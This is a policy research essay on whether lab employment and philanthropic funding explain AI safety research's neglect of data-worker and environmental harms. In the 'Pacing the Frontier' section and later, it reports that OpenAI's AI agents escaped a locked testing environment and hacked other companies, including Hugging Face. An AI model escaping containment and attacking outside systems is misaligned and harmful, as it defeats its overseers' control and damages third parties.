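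Legislators also gave environmental harm little space, though few of them hold grants from longtermists. The initiative suggests that coverage may depend on how mature a topic is, whether legal tools for it exist, and how closely it matches concepts regulators already use. Older laws may also help explain the gap. Air pollution rules already cover a power plant that supplies a data center, so the drafter of an AI bill can leave it to another office. Critics could answer that companies lobby legislators too, and the mapping cannot rule out that influence.

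The mapping is also a poor guide to what governments outside the US think or to what the law requires, because most of the documents are American proposals in English, largely at the federal level. The model also tended to overstate the coverage of documents that used the language of governance. Job quality was not among the five least covered subjects, but again we can infer almost nothing about data workers from that.

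The labs completely control one kind of document, their *frontier safety frameworks*, which are policies on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Twelve companies published these frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

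The stated purpose of these frameworks leaves little room for production harms. They concentrate on categories that the companies chose in advance, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified, so companies are unlikely to add a missing subject by following their own frameworks. Slattery and colleagues refer to the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI when they remark that companies' plans may address relatively few risks.

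A company that leaves energy use out of its framework may still discuss it elsewhere, as Meta did when it reported the electricity used to train Llama 3.1. But the omission matters because legislators have begun to rely on the frameworks. California requires large frontier developers to publish one and can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of it. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. Under such rules, companies can't be fined for a harm that they leave out of these documents.

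The frameworks also affect how outsiders measure the field. Silva's definition of safety, which excludes production harms, came from the labs' policies. A critic who suspects the labs of narrowing the field can cite this as a specific way that a lab's decision affects how university research is described.

### What each field claims

The most detailed source on the papers themselves is *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a map of both fields from Carnegie Mellon University. It covers 3,550 papers, split almost evenly between ethics and safety. The ethics half is everything published since 2018 at the field's two main conferences, except talk and workshop proposals. Safety has no equivalent conference, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended an earlier collection with papers from individual researchers and 35 safety organizations, including Anthropic,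 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, nonprofits and university groups. The two researchers listed 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks, and one of them then read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three labels.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list "crowdworker and data labour abuse" and unequal climate and environmental impacts among the risks that ethics researchers study almost alone. Safety researchers are nearly alone in studying other risks, including AI systems that improve themselves, agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. The two fields overlap in areas such as explaining models' decisions, unreliable benchmarks, gaps in governance and malicious use. Labor and environmental harms are not among the seven shared concerns that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh discuss.

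One of those shared concerns, the lack of openness about training data, comes close to the subject of labor. Ethics researchers ask where the data came from, whether it infringes copyright and whether it contains illegal or abusive material. Safety researchers ask what the data enables a model to do and how much of it the model memorizes. Neither description mentions the people who sort the data.

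Crowdworkers do appear elsewhere in the map. Safety researchers' proposed remedies include learning preferences from human feedback, which relies on people's ratings of a model's answers. The remedies from ethics include analyzing crowdworkers' labor conditions. A person paid by the task to compare two answers can thus be treated as part of a technique in one field and as a worker in the other. This is better evidence of a blind spot than any omission from a list of catastrophes, because the raters' work is part of the safety researchers' own subject. Lab ties could explain it, but so could engineers' ordinary habit of describing a method by what it achieves.

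Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for arrangements in which each field keeps to its own agenda, and they warn that problems at the boundary can go unaddressed. Human feedback looks like such a problem. They also found that the wording of safety abstracts is moving closer to that of ethics abstracts over time, but not the reverse. This may be unrelated to subject matter, since they suspect that AI writing tools are making all scientific prose more alike.

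### The missing count

The most direct test of the prediction would compare the share of safety papers that mention production harms with the same share in a comparable field. None of these studies reports that comparison. Slattery and colleagues counted general classifications of risk and excluded documents about a single kind of harm, so an article devoted to data work could not have qualified. Silva's definition of safety excluded production harms.

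Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh came closest to measuring this. They labeled each paper twice, once from its own field's list of labels and once from a combined list, so a safety paper could receive an ethics label such as data labor abuse. Their labeled dataset is public, so anyone could count those cases. The count would be rough, because one person did the labeling and an abstract seldom has room for annotators' pay or a training run's electricity bill, which authors tend to put in an appendix if they mention them at all. The dataset also leaves out blog posts, although safety researchers do much of their arguing on forums such as LessWrong.

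The sample of 1,780 safety papers would also be too small to reliably tell a rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent, which takes about 2,300 papers per group.

Full-text searches would help measure this coverage if they separated papers that study labor or environmental costs from those that mention them in a sentence. Even then, a low count would be ambiguous for most of the field, because a researcher who studies deceptive models has little reason to discuss the water used to cool data centers. Papers whose authors paid people to rate answers or write harmful prompts are a fairer sample. One could check how many report what the workers earned and what they had to look at, and compare them with papers on ordinary language processing that also used paid workers. Specialization could not explain a gap between the two groups, since both depend on the same kind of labor.

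## Employment at frontier labs

Employment at a frontier lab could keep safety researchers silent about the labor and environmental harms of producing AI through hiring, the choice of projects, the review of finished papers, or the fear of losing a job. The best-documented case of a blocked paper involves AI ethics researchers, so it is limited evidence about safety researchers.

### Hiring and computing power

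Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that people worried about large-scale risks from AI helped found all three of the best-known labs. This makes a selection effect likely, since such companies recruit people who already want to study deception or misuse.

Delaney and colleagues collected the 80 papers they found on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by research approach. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, 19 about explaining the inner workings of models, 10 about making models robust to unusual inputs, and 9 about testing for dangerous capabilities. None was about risks from interactions between AI systems.

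None of the 11 categories in "Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" covers the labor or environmental costs of building AI, because the paper defines safe AI development as building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. Its sample of 80 papers is also too small to settle whether ties to frontier labs explain the field's silence on these costs.

Delaney and colleagues' analysis of incentives is more useful. For each approach to safety research, they asked whether the work would improve a lab's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Human feedback does well on usefulness, since developers invented it for safety and then found that it also made chatbots more helpful. In three areas, including systems that are safe by design, the labs had published little or nothing and had weak incentives to start. If that analysis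 is right, employers influence the choice of topic even among researchers who all worry about catastrophes. But Delaney and colleagues inferred the incentives without observing any lab's decisions, and could not count unpublished work.

By the same three criteria, a lab has little reason to pay for a study of traumatized data workers. Energy is more complicated. Research that cuts the electricity needed to train a model saves the lab money, so employees may write freely about efficiency while avoiding the question of how many data centers the company should build.

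The largest category, human feedback, also depends on data workers. Delaney and colleagues mention that collecting enough feedback might become prohibitively expensive and slow, which is one reason researchers have tried using AI systems as raters. So the labs' safety researchers have reason to think about this workforce, though as an expense and a bottleneck.

Kneese (2023), in a report for the AI Now Institute, describes how technology companies' priorities affect work on carbon emissions. Developers can reduce a model's emissions by training it when and where more of the grid's power is renewable. Hugging Face's BLOOM has a smaller carbon footprint than OpenAI's GPT-3, partly because it used cleaner electricity. But developers don't always control the schedule, and their managers may care more about cost, performance and shipping quickly.

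Kneese also argues that companies tend to stop at measurement. An employee may be free to calculate and even publish a carbon footprint but find that nobody has the power or the wish to act on it. The publication would still count as attention to the environment in a tally of papers. She cites research by David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus, who found that developers at one end of a long supply chain lose their sense of responsibility for the rest of it. That could explain silence about data workers even without pressure from an employer, especially if a contractor hires those workers. Her report is about technology companies in general, though, and does not compare their staff with researchers elsewhere.

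### The Stochastic Parrots dispute

In September 2020 Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, asked Bender whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. They decided to write a paper together, and Mitchell was one of their co-authors. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) gives the fullest account of what followed.

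"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" contained no new experiments. It reviewed earlier work on the problems of large models, including the energy that training consumes and the difficulty of documenting bias in enormous datasets. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, knew about the paper by October. It passed the company's internal review and was submitted to a conference.

In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru's manager then read her a list of objections that he had been told not to send her. According to her notes, the list included complaints that the paper treated topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture of the technology.

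Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she would leave after making sure her team could cope. She also wrote to an internal mailing list, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices." Kacholia rejected the offer, criticized the message to the list, and told Gebru that her employment should end sooner than she had proposed. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. The emails that Simonite quotes partly support both accounts, since Gebru had threatened to leave but Google chose the date.

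Kneese writes that Google fired both Gebru and Mitchell because the paper's arguments made the company uncomfortable. Google disputes this in both cases. It says it dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 for breaking its code of conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential documents. Mitchell had used a script to retrieve notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory.

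Dean brought the environment into the dispute when he said that the paper fell below Google's standard for publication, partly because its section on energy did not cite newer work on reducing the energy large models use. Many AI researchers found this unconvincing, since authors usually fix a missing citation by adding it. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

Google's best-known objection concerned a production harm, but it may not have been the real reason for blocking the paper. Simonite could not establish who made that decision or why. One Google employee said resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising, and Google was already using a large language model in its search engine. Others suspected rival teams felt the authors were intruding on their work. Gebru had also clashed with managers over the company's treatment of women and Black employees. Any of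 these could have led Google to block the paper even if it had never mentioned electricity.

Gebru and Mitchell worked on ethics, and nobody has documented a lab blocking a safety researcher's paper on data work or emissions. But Google's review also affected researchers outside the ethics team. Nicholas Carlini, another researcher there, complained that company lawyers had changed a different paper on large language models, playing down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's own technology. Google then told its researchers that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. A safety researcher who wanted to write about a data center's power supply would presumably have needed that input too.

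The case is also a poor guide to ordinary practice, because journalists rarely hear about reviews that end in a few edits. Other Google researchers told Simonite that authors can usually resolve managers' objections. Companies also differ. In 2018, while Gebru worked at Microsoft, she and a colleague showed that face-analysis software from several companies, including Microsoft, often misjudged the gender of Black women. A product manager questioned her about the study, and her lab then promoted press coverage of it.

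Google did not suppress the paper, which became famous partly because of the dispute. If the episode silenced anyone, it was probably colleagues who chose safer subjects afterward. Simonite reports that some of them feared closer policing of their work, but there is no way to count any papers they decided not to write.

### Shares and the fear of dismissal

Lab employees often own shares in the company, which gives them a reason not to damage it, but this direct incentive is small. Suppose a researcher holds shares worth $2 million, and her article on data workers lowers the company's value by a hundredth of a percent. She loses $200. Dismissal would cost her much more, since employees usually earn their shares over several years and lose any they haven't yet earned if they leave. Equity therefore matters mainly because it makes losing the job more expensive. For donors with large stakes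 in a lab, the direct loss could be considerable.

People who work on ethics and sustainability have particular reason to worry. Kneese says they are often among the first to be laid off, and they may struggle to find comparable work elsewhere. When Gebru left Google, ethics jobs were scarcer outside big companies and paid much less, particularly for people without a doctorate in computer science.

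People who expect colleagues to read a draft may soften it without being afraid or being asked to. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the foundation Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, he wrote a post about the move. He showed it to communications staff at both organizations before publishing it, though he stated that he spoke only for himself. His example suggests that this kind of caution can arise at a foundation as well as at a lab.

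### DeepMind's lists of risks

A year after Gebru left Google, which owned DeepMind, Laura Weidinger and her DeepMind colleagues published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). They state that training and operating language models can have high environmental costs.

They were less clear about data work. Their revised 2022 list, which Slattery and colleagues reproduce, marks environmental harm from operating language models as "observed," and inequality and worse jobs as "anticipated." By then data work was well established. ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures that transformed the field in the previous decade, had relied on contractors paid small sums to tag a billion images. The "anticipated" entry is therefore probably about jobs that AI may change in the future, rather than data work.

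DeepMind's researchers described the environmental harm as already happening but gave data workers no obvious place, even though expanding data centers is worth far more to a lab than keeping data workers' wages low. This counts against the view that money decides what lab researchers leave out. Ordinary habits of classification explain the omission better, since people who write general lists of AI risks also tend to think of labor as a matter of automation.

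Google may have treated the two publications differently for reasons that had little to do with the environment. Gebru wrote with outsiders, she and her co-authors mentioned Google's own model more than a dozen times, and she had a history of conflict with management. DeepMind was also a separate organization until it merged with Google's main AI group in 2023. Weidinger still worked at Google in 2026, so she did not lose her job for publishing on environmental harm. It is harder to say whether DeepMind would have let her publish an estimate of its own models' emissions, which would have been a better test of the lab's tolerance.

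### Companies and universities compared

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compare research from companies and universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. The model then put each of these papers in one of eight categories.

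None of the eight categories is for labor or the environment. A paper about data workers might have been counted under "ethics and bias" or "policy and governance," and the totals wouldn't show it separately. The study therefore can't show whether lab employees write less about production harms. It does help test the critics' fourth prediction, that people with lab ties will also avoid other subjects that could cost the labs money.

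Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight sensitive subjects. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counts as half a paper for OpenAI. The percentages below are shares of the resulting totals of 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
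|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medical uses | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behavior | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Company researchers gave about a third as much attention to misinformation as university researchers did, and about two-fifths as much to medical uses. They gave twice as much to accuracy, which makes commercial sense because customers want a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. One would expect this pattern if employers influenced the choice of subject. It is more notable because companies hold the records of how people use their products, so they are better placed than universities to study misinformation or medical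 advice.

Company and university researchers both wrote very little about copyright, which doesn't fit the idea that working for a lab explains which subjects researchers avoid. Nearly 30 copyright lawsuits were under way against AI developers, so company researchers should have had more reason to avoid the subject. The two groups also gave about equal attention to disclosure and auditing, which can embarrass a company too. There were too few papers to conclude much from either result.

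Strauss and colleagues also found that research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at universities than at the companies. They attribute the companies' priorities partly to commercial incentives and partly to a belief in existential risk, which they think spread from the companies into universities. Their comparison can't separate the two, because a lab employee may have both. A company may also have studied some of the neglected subjects without publishing the results. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because it was keeping results from competitors.

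### Pacing the Frontier

Employees' public statements are a further test, because signing a letter requires no computing power or paper review. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier." Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary.

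*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reprints the full text of the letter, which had 1,224 signatories. They warned that automating AI research could make capabilities grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They did not mention data workers, electricity, water or pollution.

The statement's omissions, like those of the 2023 open letter, are weak evidence of neglect, because the text is short and its organizers wanted as many signatures as possible. Thezvi, who supports the statement, admires how its wording let people sign without agreeing that a slowdown is needed now, or even on what the dangers are. He also complains that opponents equate it with joining "the anti-datacenter crowd." Anyone drafting such a letter would have a tactical reason to leave out data centers, regardless of who employed the signatories.

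Critics have good reasons to deny that the statement is a counterexample to the fourth prediction, even though slowing down could cost a lab billions. The signatories asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown, and any eventual limits would also bind competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Altman had already said on a podcast that it might be necessary to pace AI development, so employees of either lab who signed were agreeing with their bosses.

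Even so, when a user called akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, 267 of its 1,134 entries were anonymous, including dozens from Anthropic. Some may have feared their managers, but Amodei's name was near the top of the list, so they may have been more worried about hostile strangers online.

Others took stronger positions than their employers. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want "an indefinite ban on AI development." Carlsmith linked to an essay on restraining AI development that he had published in March 2026, after he moved to Anthropic.

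One comment did mention the environment. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for binding regulation, citing risks to safety, labor markets, democratic institutions and the environment. "Labor markets" seems to refer to jobs lost to AI rather than data work, and her job title is not given, so she may not be a safety researcher. Weidinger's comment asked for assurances that the technology would serve the public interest but did not mention the environment, though she had published on it at DeepMind.

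Signing the statement was most common at Anthropic. Thezvi quotes an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8 percent of its employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its DeepMind division. Anthropic may attract people who fear advanced AI, or its leaders' support may have made signing easier. Nonprofits helped organize the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, so the number of signatures partly reflects how well the organizers reached each company.

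Lab employees have also opposed their employers' commercial interests more directly. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a different letter urging the companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time. In 2018 Google employees pressed the company to abandon a contract for analyzing drone footage, and Google did not renew it.

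Given these letters, a general fear of speaking out probably doesn't explain the silence about production harms. People who will publicly oppose a military contract could also demand better pay for data workers. They haven't organized a comparable letter about it, which suggests that they care less about the subject or know less about it. Employment could still help explain the silence if labs attract people with those priorities.

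### Advice against working at a lab

Some of the harshest critics of working at frontier labs are safety researchers. Joe Rogero works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic unless its development stops. In June 2025 he wrote that he always says no when software engineers ask him whether to take a job at a frontier lab. Remmelt Ellen makes a related case against safety work at the labs in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*.

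Much of Rogero's account of how labs influence their staff could have come from an AI ethics researcher. He thinks commercial pressure distorts what employees think, do and say. In his view, most safety work at labs enables or excuses the building of more powerful models, and labs favor research they can apply to their next product. His example is human feedback, the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' map, which made chatbots marketable. He adds that employees may have signed agreements not to take important findings elsewhere, and that a lab that can't legally fire a whistleblower can still keep that person away from sensitive work.

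Rogero offers these as arguments against a career choice, with little systematic evidence, and he recommends MIRI among other alternative employers. Discussion of his advice persuaded him that it might be worth having at least a few competent, safety-minded people inside the labs, so that the safety movement knows what is happening there if the labs become more secretive. He still doubted that one more researcher at Anthropic would help.

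His reasons for staying away are all about the danger of superhuman AI. He doesn't mention the treatment of data workers or the pollution from data centers, though either would strengthen a case against working for these companies. His MIRI colleague Nate Soares criticized "Pacing the Frontier" for understating the chance that AI destroys civilization. Kneese criticizes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's models, for saying after he resigned from Google that AI might prove more urgent than climate change. None of the three men had a lab job to protect when he set those priorities.

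## Who funds safety research outside the labs

Researchers who take Rogero's advice and stay out of the labs still need funding, and the most likely source is a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gebru's claim that research priorities follow funding was mostly about donors like these.

### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and another $352 million in August 2026 alone. It expected to pass $1 billion by the end of the year. Its largest safety grant, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million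 over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may deceive their users, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another early investor in Anthropic, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It gave about $35 million to AI safety in 2025 and planned to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Several of Tallinn's published priorities would cost the labs a great deal, including speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches. He also wants regulators to certify data centers, but as a way to restrict AI, so certification presumably wouldn't have to prevent local pollution.

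The labs' own grants to outsiders are small by comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, gave out $4 million through its AI Safety Fund in late 2024 and a little over $5 million in late 2025, largely to test models for dangerous abilities. Those grants total less than 2 percent of what Coefficient committed in the same two years. Anthropic has also given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs political candidates who support AI safety regulation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Transformer, a news site, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

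Governments are the other big source. In 2023 Britain announced £100 million for the task force that became its AI Security Institute, and Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union followed with smaller sums. Whether government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as some people conclude, depends on how one counts. In one 2026 count of individual grants and programs, governments account for about $339 million in total and philanthropists for about $415 million, with governments ahead only in the last few years.

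Even that lead is doubtful. The count includes whole multi-year budgets, such as Canada's 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, as if governments had already paid them out. For 2024 it lists about $28 million from Open Philanthropy for technical safety, a sixth of what the foundation reports for a somewhat wider category, and it has no total for 2025. The foundation's own figures for those two years add up to $519 million, more than the count's total for all governments in all years. Governments have become a serious second source, but one foundation still provides more.

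A government ministry doesn't own shares in Anthropic, so public money could support researchers without that particular tie. Governments have their own priorities, however. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which doesn't suggest a growing interest in data workers. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

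### Donors with shares in the labs

Most of Coefficient's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. The OpenAI donation gave them no shares. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with the couple, served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). He later joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president.

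The couple's Anthropic stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. Early that year, they had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large gain would go back into philanthropy. Tuna said they wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest." The couple shouldn't get richer if Anthropic's value rises, but their philanthropy would have more money, and the organizations they fund could receive more.

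This gives the foundation a small financial interest in Anthropic. In late 2025 the stake equaled about 2 percent of the roughly $21 billion that Moskovitz and the couple's foundation held. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times report that expected the investment to be worth billions. If it was worth $3 billion and a grantee's article on data workers lowered Anthropic's value by a hundredth of a percent, the vehicle would lose $300,000. Coefficient now commits that much to AI safety in under three hours.

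Personal connections could matter more than the shares. Moskovitz was formerly a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board, and it is harder to fund criticism of people one knows. Yet he has said publicly that he worries Anthropic and the rest of the industry are moving too fast for society to control, and saying so is unlikely to protect his investment.

About a decade ago, years before Anthropic existed, Moskovitz and Tuna gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute to reduce the risks of AI. This also counts against the idea that the shares created their interest in AI risk. Critics could still argue that the investment has since kept them from taking up other subjects.

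FTX is a simpler case because it no longer has a stake in Anthropic. It invested $500 million, and its bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for $884 million to repay customers. Its charitable fund paid out at least $18.7 million for AI safety in 2022 before it collapsed.

The people who own the most stock in Anthropic are only starting to become major donors. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the IPO price. That is 16 times what Coefficient has given to all causes in its history. A 0.01 percent fall in Anthropic's value would cut the pledge by about $11 million, so these donors would have a stronger reason to avoid embarrassing the company. Anthropic also plans to set aside 5 percent of its shares for a public benefit fund.

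Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Their expected donations therefore can't have caused much of the silence in papers already published, although people hoping for grants may adjust their plans early. Transformer quotes Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. He also favors measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Better pay for data workers would meet that standard more easily than limits on electricity use.

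### How funders choose questions

Coefficient Giving openly tries to influence which questions researchers study. It encourages the groups it supports to make bigger plans, helps create organizations that its staff think should exist, and expects to turn down many good proposals in favor of its highest priorities. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the main investigator. In October 2025 the foundation acknowledged that it held a concentrated share of the field's philanthropic funding and urged other donors to correct its "blind spots."

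So funding does shape the research agenda, but it is unclear whether it pushes out work on production harms. If Coefficient had turned down Irving and his colleagues, they would probably not be studying data workers instead.

A funder can also change what a field studies without persuading any researcher to change subjects. In a hypothetical field, 100 researchers each write one paper a year, 10 of them on production harms. A donor supports 30 of the other 90, and each of the 30 uses the money to hire two colleagues, who each write one paper a year on subjects other than production harms. The field now produces 160 papers a year, and the share on production harms has fallen from 10 percent to just over 6 percent.

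*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls the corporate version of this process "industrial selection." A company finds scientists whose views or methods already suit it, pays them, and otherwise leaves them alone. The funding helps them publish more, which brings promotions and more grants, so they gain influence over other researchers. This can explain silence among honest researchers, and interviews with them would reveal no pressure because there was none.

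### The evidence from medicine

Most of the medical evidence is about how sponsors affect a study's results. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites a 2017 review from Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical studies, as evidence that research funded by drug companies tends to favor those companies. It also cites an analysis of nutrition research, in which studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favorable conclusions as studies with no industry funding.

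If safety grants biased results, we would expect papers that play down the harms of data work. Critics instead complain that safety researchers write almost nothing about those harms, so evidence about biased results doesn't transfer directly.

Evidence about the choice of research questions comes more from individual cases. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention that Coca-Cola paid for extensive research on inactivity and obesity, and that tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Inactivity and asbestos are real dangers, but the research helped the sponsors by drawing attention to causes other than sugar and cigarettes.

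Their clearest example of selection is the study of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Drug companies funded only scientists whose methods tended to find the drugs safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent because of that funding.

This last case is the closest to AI safety, since it requires only a funder with firm views and a field that depends on its money. Berger told Smith that organizations like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. Unlike the drug companies, which sold the drugs, Coefficient doesn't sell AI, and it funds research that can damage companies that do. Redwood, for instance, helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

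The soda and tobacco cases fit safety research less well. Research on exercise offers another explanation of obesity, but research on deceptive models doesn't offer one for why content moderators develop post-traumatic stress. Technology companies that use this tactic also tend to shift the blame to users, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, while safety researchers mostly look for faults in the product. Research on extinction could still draw public attention away from data centers, as Loi and colleagues worry, but the medical evidence doesn't show that it has.

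### Counting ties in computer science

Company money is common across computer science. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2020 paper by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, found that the large majority of academic computer scientists they examined had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken its money. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reproduce this result in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. The Abdallas also compared NeurIPS to a hypothetical leading health policy conference with tobacco companies as its main sponsors.

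"At some point" covers anything from a long career at Google to one small award in graduate school. If nearly everyone has a tie, ties can't explain why one computer scientist writes about data work and another doesn't, though they could help explain why hardly any do.

Bosten and Kleinberg measured company ties more precisely, but they counted only authors' affiliations. They searched for company names and abbreviations such as "GmbH" in the affiliations on 58,687 papers from the main venues for language-processing research between 2000 and 2024. At least one author had a company affiliation on 27.65 percent of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. Only 2.68 percent of the papers came from companies without academic co-authors.

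Bosten and Kleinberg cite a study of 22 million scientific articles in which 3.7 percent of authors with a single affiliation worked for a company. The gap between this figure and the one for language-processing research is smaller than it looks, because the language-processing figure is a share of papers rather than of authors. If each author had a 3.7 percent chance of working for a company, independently of the others, about 17 percent of papers with five authors would include at least one company employee. Language-processing research still has more company involvement than that, though not seven times as much.

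These venues publish both safety and ethics papers, so the figures are relevant to both fields. But Bosten and Kleinberg count every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, whether or not it changed the paper. They didn't examine the papers' topics, and their method misses professors who hold company grants. They suggest comparing what researchers publish before and after joining a company. The critics need that kind of study to support their argument.

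Funding disclosures in papers are an unreliable way to find grants. Using Meta's research blog, Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people who had received grants or fellowships from the company. In a large database of publications, they found only 472 papers in which independent academics acknowledged Meta's money. Comparing people with papers is rough, but a researcher with a fellowship usually publishes more than one paper. They blame lax norms rather than deliberate concealment, and found authors who disclosed company funding but declared no competing interests.

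Safety researchers who have lab money are hard to compare with those who don't, because authors may not mention a grant from a lab, and a foundation grant doesn't show which shares the foundation's donors own.

### Safety researchers on their own funding

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, who do safety research themselves, make much the same complaint as the critics. They are responding to the demand that governments wait for strong evidence before regulating AI. They argue that the existing evidence is biased because companies decide what to disclose and fund many of the people who study them, and because some harms are much easier to measure than others. A government that waits for more evidence therefore tends to neglect the harms that companies have little interest in studying.

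Their main example is a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Five of its 17 authors also had positions at for-profit companies, including Meta, that the article didn't list. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations but doesn't name the companies. Casper and colleagues think readers might have interpreted the article differently if they had known about these positions.

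In their discussion of biased evidence, Casper and colleagues worry about harms such as hidden racial bias in models, social divisions in India that Western researchers overlook, and sudden disasters with no precedent. They don't mention data work or electricity. Researchers can evidently suspect industry influence and still leave out the harms of producing AI, so fear of offending a funder isn't the only possible reason for the omission.

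METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, told Transformer that it doesn't take donations from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published conflict-of-interest policies on donations from lab employees when Transformer checked in March 2026.

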